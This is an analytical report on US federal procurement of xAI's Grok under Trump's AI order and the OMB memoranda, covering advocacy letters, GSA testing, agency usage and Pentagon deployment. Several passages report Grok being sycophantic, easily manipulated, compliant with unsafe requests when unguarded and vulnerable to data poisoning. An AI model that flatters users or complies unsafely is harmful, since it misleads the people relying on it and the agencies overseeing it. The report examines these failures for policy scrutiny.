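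The order gives weaker support to the coalition's case about the images of women and children. It defines a large language model by its "natural-language responses", and undressing someone in a photograph is not obviously a failure of truthfulness or neutrality. The order's complaint about pictures of the Pope suggests that Trump did not mean to exclude images, but the coalition was wise to argue this part of its case mainly from M-25-21.

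A literal reading of the truth-seeking principle would also stop agencies from buying any current language model, because all of them sometimes give false answers to factual questions. The order avoids this by referring to how companies *develop* their models and by telling OMB to account for technical limitations. Grok's bad answers are therefore serious evidence against xAI's methods, but a single bad answer does not automatically breach the order.

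### When the order began to bind

The duty to buy only compliant models was not clearly immediate. Agency heads "shall" do so "in consideration of guidance" that OMB had 120 days to write, until November 20, 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts signed after that guidance. They must add the terms to older contracts only where this is practicable and the contract allows it.

OMB issued the guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, eleven weeks after GSA announced the Grok deal, so GSA did not break the rule on contract terms in September. If Grok did not meet the principles, the coalition could fairly say that GSA had acted against the order's stated policy, but that is a weaker accusation than saying GSA broke the law.

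The third letter, sent in February, was the coalition's first since the guidance was finished more than seven weeks earlier, but it does not cite that guidance. The groups again relied on M-25-21 and M-25-22, which OMB had issued more than three months before Trump signed the order.

### A broader rule and no way to enforce it

The coalition overlooked an order from Trump's first term that suited its purpose better. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020) directs agencies to ensure that their AI applications are accurate, reliable and resistant to manipulation. Agencies must test them regularly and should have a way to deactivate any that perform inconsistently with their intended use. These duties are not limited to high-impact uses. OMB cites the 2020 order in both April memoranda, and Trump's 2025 order builds on it.

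The coalition could have cited the 2020 order to support much of the demand that fell outside the high-impact rule. It would still have needed evidence of how Grok performed in an agency's own work, and the argument would not have applied to the Pentagon, which the order excludes. The Pentagon was the main subject of the coalition's February press release, Public Citizen's *New Letter Warns Next Grok ‘Mistake’ Could Be Leaked National Security Files*, but the letter itself does not mention it. M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, so they would have given the coalition little basis for opposing Grok on classified networks.

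The signatories could not have sued under the orders alone, because both contain a clause denying anyone an enforceable right against the government. OMB also said in a footnote that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. Friedler (2026) calls the memoranda "intermediate instruments", specific enough for officials to act on and general enough to cover many agencies. Friedler also notes that the Trump administration still requires agencies to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI, a rule it kept from the Biden era. But enforcement depends largely on OMB, whose director, Vought, had signed both April memoranda.

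For that reason the coalition's case is stronger as a request than as a claim of legal duty. Branch argues that the government has both the authority and an obligation to suspend Grok. The obligation is doubtful, but the authority is much easier to accept, since OMB sets the policies that agencies must follow and nothing in these rules requires it to wait for a proven violation before ordering a pause. M-25-22 also advises agencies to plan for ending use of an AI system when its performance changes, which supports Branch's view that an earlier approval should not be permanent.

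### Grok, or every language model

The coalition's wider claim in August, that agencies should trust no language model until Congress legislates, is hard to reconcile with a case against Grok in particular. If the claim is right, Grok's record hardly matters, because agencies would have to stop using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini too, whatever a compliance review found. GSA could also easily reply that the groups object to AI in government generally and have picked the vendor with the worst publicity.

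One can believe both that no model is ready and that Grok is the least ready. But singling out Grok on that basis requires comparing it with other models, and in August the coalition cited incidents rather than a comparison. ADL had not yet published the tests in which Grok finished last of six.

Branch rejects the demand for comparison, arguing that flaws in other models do not excuse a system that has crossed clear boundaries. His argument holds where a rule sets a fixed minimum, because a product below it fails however bad its rivals are. Trump's order sets no such minimum for truthfulness, so an official deciding how much error to tolerate will naturally compare Grok with other models.

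The coalition did not repeat the wider claim in October or February. By asking for a compliance determination, it accepted that a language model could in principle be found compliant.

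## What the government said, tested and did

In October 2025 the coalition asked OMB whether anyone had evaluated Grok against Trump's order. Public Citizen told Decrypt in November that OMB had answered neither that letter nor the one sent in August. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement of February 27, 2026, mentions a third letter, which OMB had received less than four weeks earlier, but no reply. OMB's silence is weak evidence of what it thought, because it had no duty to reply and officials often ignore advocacy groups.

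Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave conditional answers to senators' questions on September 10, 2025. The coalition later claimed that he had acknowledged a violation of Trump's order, but an official can agree that a certain kind of output would break a rule without finding that a particular product has broken it. The order gives Kratsios's office a consulting role in OMB's guidance, so his reading of the rule matters, but his office does not decide which chatbots agencies buy.

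Democrats on the House Oversight Committee raised concerns about Grok with GSA in the summer of 2025, according to FedScoop. On the day Kratsios testified, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about its xAI contract (Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). In a second letter, Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and whether xAI had dealt with problems that other agencies had found. She wanted answers by March 30. As members of the minority party, these Democrats could ask for documents but could not compel anyone to produce them.

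### GSA's tests and GSA's warnings

An unnamed GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team, with data scientists from the Office of the Chief Data Officer, had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 before the OneGov deal. The team looked for systemic biases and tried to reproduce the reported failures and find their root cause. It gave the results to the chief data officer's office, which concluded that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines.

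Those were sensible things to test, but the official did not say whether the team had reproduced the failures, and GSA published no results. An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce them would not have been very reassuring, because a tester using Grok through another service would not have had the X bot's extra instructions unless they added them.

The official also did not mention Grok 4 Fast, the other model in the deal. GSA may have considered it covered by the tests on Grok 4. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had told FedScoop that summer that the agency approved "model families" based on how they did on its evaluations.

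GSA offered Grok to every agency before it was willing to add the model to USAi, its own platform where federal employees can try out different models. Soon after the deal, Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reported that Grok was missing from USAi because of ongoing internal safety testing. Models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were already there.

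Five months later, USAi displayed xAI's logo but still did not offer its models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had sent the agency's leaders a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the problems reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to edge cases. Wilkins's summary of the Journal's story, *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok*, said that GSA considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

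GSA's two accounts can both be true. An "unguarded configuration" is presumably Grok without protective instructions or filters, and a model can fail badly without them but behave acceptably once a customer adds them. This would also fit the SplxAI tests that the coalition cited.

GSA's handling of USAi casts doubt on this explanation. GSA controls the platform and, according to Fast Company, had already written suggested prompts telling chatbots to stay factual and nonpartisan. If such precautions were enough, GSA could have used them and added Grok to the platform. More likely, GSA applied a lower standard to selling Grok than to hosting it. That is defensible if each agency does its own checks before using a product, but those agencies would have needed GSA's report to know what to check.

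Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA commissioner who had asked colleagues to put Grok back on the schedule, did not dispute the report in the statement The Wall Street Journal printed. He said GSA had followed established procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule.

GSA could have removed it quickly. Branch had told Decrypt that the government could take the chatbot down in a day, and GSA soon showed that he was roughly right about its powers. In early 2026 Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from both USAi and the purchasing schedule. It cited the president's directive and no test of Claude. (GSA's catalogue listed a Claude offer in August 2026, so either the removal did not last or the catalogue was out of date.)

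Warnings about Grok also came from outside GSA. The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns particular to Grok, according to The Wall Street Journal. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that questioned, in memos it circulated, whether Grok met government ethics standards. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

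Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the NSA examined an older version of Grok than any GSA sold. But officials at three agencies are unlikely to have invented similar complaints. Some officials found Grok's behaviour useful because it played the adversary well in war games.

### What M-26-04 requires

By then, OMB had issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), as its guidance on Trump's order. Vought did not name Grok or any other model in it. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which the coalition had also cut in August.

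Agencies must request at least four things when they seek offers for a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles, which can be a general inbox

xAI, which already publishes model cards, could probably supply all of these. A company can meet this minimum without giving an agency any results from a test of political bias.

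OMB let agencies decide whether to also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A careful buyer would want Grok's system prompts, given how often xAI changed its instructions in 2025. But OMB warned that an agency buying through a reseller, as Grok's customers do through Carahsoft, may have trouble getting information from the developer.

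Vought required every agency to obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies with the principles. This requirement is close to the compliance determination the coalition had demanded in October, and much closer than anything in the April memoranda. It would have strengthened the February letter, although agencies do not have to publish their conclusions.

What an agency must do about Grok depends mainly on when it placed its order:

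| Situation | Requirement under M-26-04 |
|---|---|
| Agency ordered Grok in October 2025 | Add the new terms where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend the contract |
| Agency ordered Grok in January 2026 at the 42-cent price | Include the new terms in the order |
| Agency buys an image generator | Use the guidance for documentation requests where practicable |
| Agency uses Grok in a national security system | Exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance |

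The second case matters most for the OneGov deal. The rule covers each new order, so agencies that ordered later could not avoid it by relying on the earlier date of GSA's agreement. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report biased answers. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Enforcement is weaker than the word "must" suggests. OMB told agencies to write contracts that they could terminate if the vendor *refuses* to correct a violation. If the July 2025 failure recurred and xAI fixed it as quickly, an agency would have a weak case for termination on this ground.

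The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, is in some respects stricter than OMB's minimum. It calls for bias testing, notice of model updates and an impact assessment before purchase. But until further guidance, it leaves out management and operating contracts, the kind under which contractors run the national laboratories. These include the contract for Lawrence Livermore, where the department was piloting Grok.

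The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, but that buyers may adapt the template language to the risk of each purchase.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA also wrote its own contract terms for language models. Its June 2026 draft drew more than 75 comments, and the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The law firm Covington reported that GSA announced the final text on September 28 and that it took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use new terms before completing formal rulemaking.

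In the final version, GSA dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could use that phrase to reject companies over content they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

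Two other terms suit Grok's history better. A contractor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. Such a notice could easily have come too late in July 2025, when the whole episode lasted less than a day, but an agency would at least learn from it that its earlier tests were out of date. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency with this clause in its contract can therefore suspend its own use of Grok without the government-wide suspension that the coalition wanted from OMB.

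Existing Grok customers may not have the clause, because contracting officers can choose whether to add it to older contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include the clause in a November 6 update to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue through which agencies buy Grok.

### How much agencies used Grok

Few civilian agencies seem to have wanted Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, published in May 2026, examined the AI inventories that agencies submitted to OMB for 2025. Among the more than 400 entries that named a vendor, Reuters counted three for Grok, 234 for tools based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude.

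The count of three Grok entries is probably too low. All three come from the part of the inventory that covers more ambitious projects, and they describe limited tests at Lawrence Livermore and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters separately found the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services using Grok for simple jobs, such as first drafts and social media posts. OpenAI and Microsoft had 140 entries in the part for more ambitious projects alone, so 140 to three may be the fairer comparison.

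The inventory has other gaps. Many agencies left the vendor's name blank, and agencies disagreed about what counts as a use. The data exclude the Pentagon and most national security work, and a single entry can cover five employees or five thousand. Agencies also had little time to adopt Grok through GSA's offer, which began only in late September 2025. The OpenAI total, by contrast, includes Microsoft Copilot, and agencies already used Microsoft software.

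This makes the data poor evidence that agencies avoided Grok because of its safety record, though it doesn't make it likely that Grok was popular. One Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers preferred other models because Grok was "just not the best model out there". Another person said xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs in April because the chatbot did not meet the department's requirements. That person did not say which requirements.

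The kind of use matters more to the coalition's legal case than the number of uses. Drafting and social media posts are hard to describe as high-impact AI. The election commission's test deserves more attention because of the work the agency does, but the commission told Reuters only that its evaluation was "ongoing".

### The Pentagon and America.gov

The Pentagon was officially more enthusiastic. In January 2026, while Malaysia and Indonesia were blocking the chatbot over sexualised images, Hegseth announced that Grok would go live inside the department later that month, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Grok did not reach GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, until August 31. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reported that Grok for Government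 had Impact Level 5 accreditation, which allows it to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department suggested using it for tasks such as market research and supply-chain management.

The Pentagon reportedly agreed in February to let Grok into classified systems, and in May xAI became one of seven companies to deploy on its classified networks, according to Reuters. These are national security systems, so M-26-04 does not bind the Pentagon there. But much of the work on GenAI.mil is ordinary administration, which OMB's rules probably cover.

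The classified agreement is weak evidence of whether officials thought Grok was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios, a condition Anthropic rejected. The Pentagon may simply have wanted a supplier that would accept this condition. Gregory Allen, who had worked on the department's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude equal in performance.

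On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot run by GSA that answers questions about government services from about 29,000 official websites. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said Gemini and Grok power the site. *America.gov, the US government's AI chatbot, contradicted Trump on day one* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google confirmed its part in a blog post. The site does not prominently identify its models, and it is unclear from Gebbia's reported remark whether Grok writes the answers, helps with searches or does something else.

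Nobody outside the project can tell which model produced the chatbot's responses, so it is hard to credit or blame Grok for them. Asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot accurately replied that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome, contradicting Trump. While he was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse political questions, according to the Associated Press story that Stan cites.

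America.gov, which reportedly runs on Grok, is a guarded configuration. It limits its sources to government websites, links to them and declines some subjects, so GSA could operate it without contradicting its team's warning about unguarded configurations of Grok. But because the public uses the site directly, it is also the kind of service for which OMB suggested that agencies might need extra documents from the vendor. The coalition had asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, but OMB was now helping to build the site. Trump's order gave the office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their services.

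Trump may have used Grok himself. In a letter of October 28, 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited press reports that he spent hours talking to it during a meeting with Musk in December 2025, and that he asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The Democrats asked Trump whether this was true and told him that the law required him to preserve any such exchanges. Their evidence is second-hand. The rules on buying AI would also not obviously apply, because a conversation in the Oval Office is not an agency purchase.

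xAI was meanwhile still seeking wider security approval for civilian work. In May 2026 it had recently begun to pursue FedRAMP High authorisation, the programme's level for the most sensitive unclassified data, with the Agriculture Department as its sponsor. Three of the department's technology staff told Reuters that they did not know of anyone there using Grok.

GSA had extended some OneGov deals by August, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026), and it renewed OpenAI's deal in September. xAI's offer ends in March 2027. Before an agency uses an option to keep Grok after that, it must add the Unbiased AI Principles to its contract, if it has not already done so.
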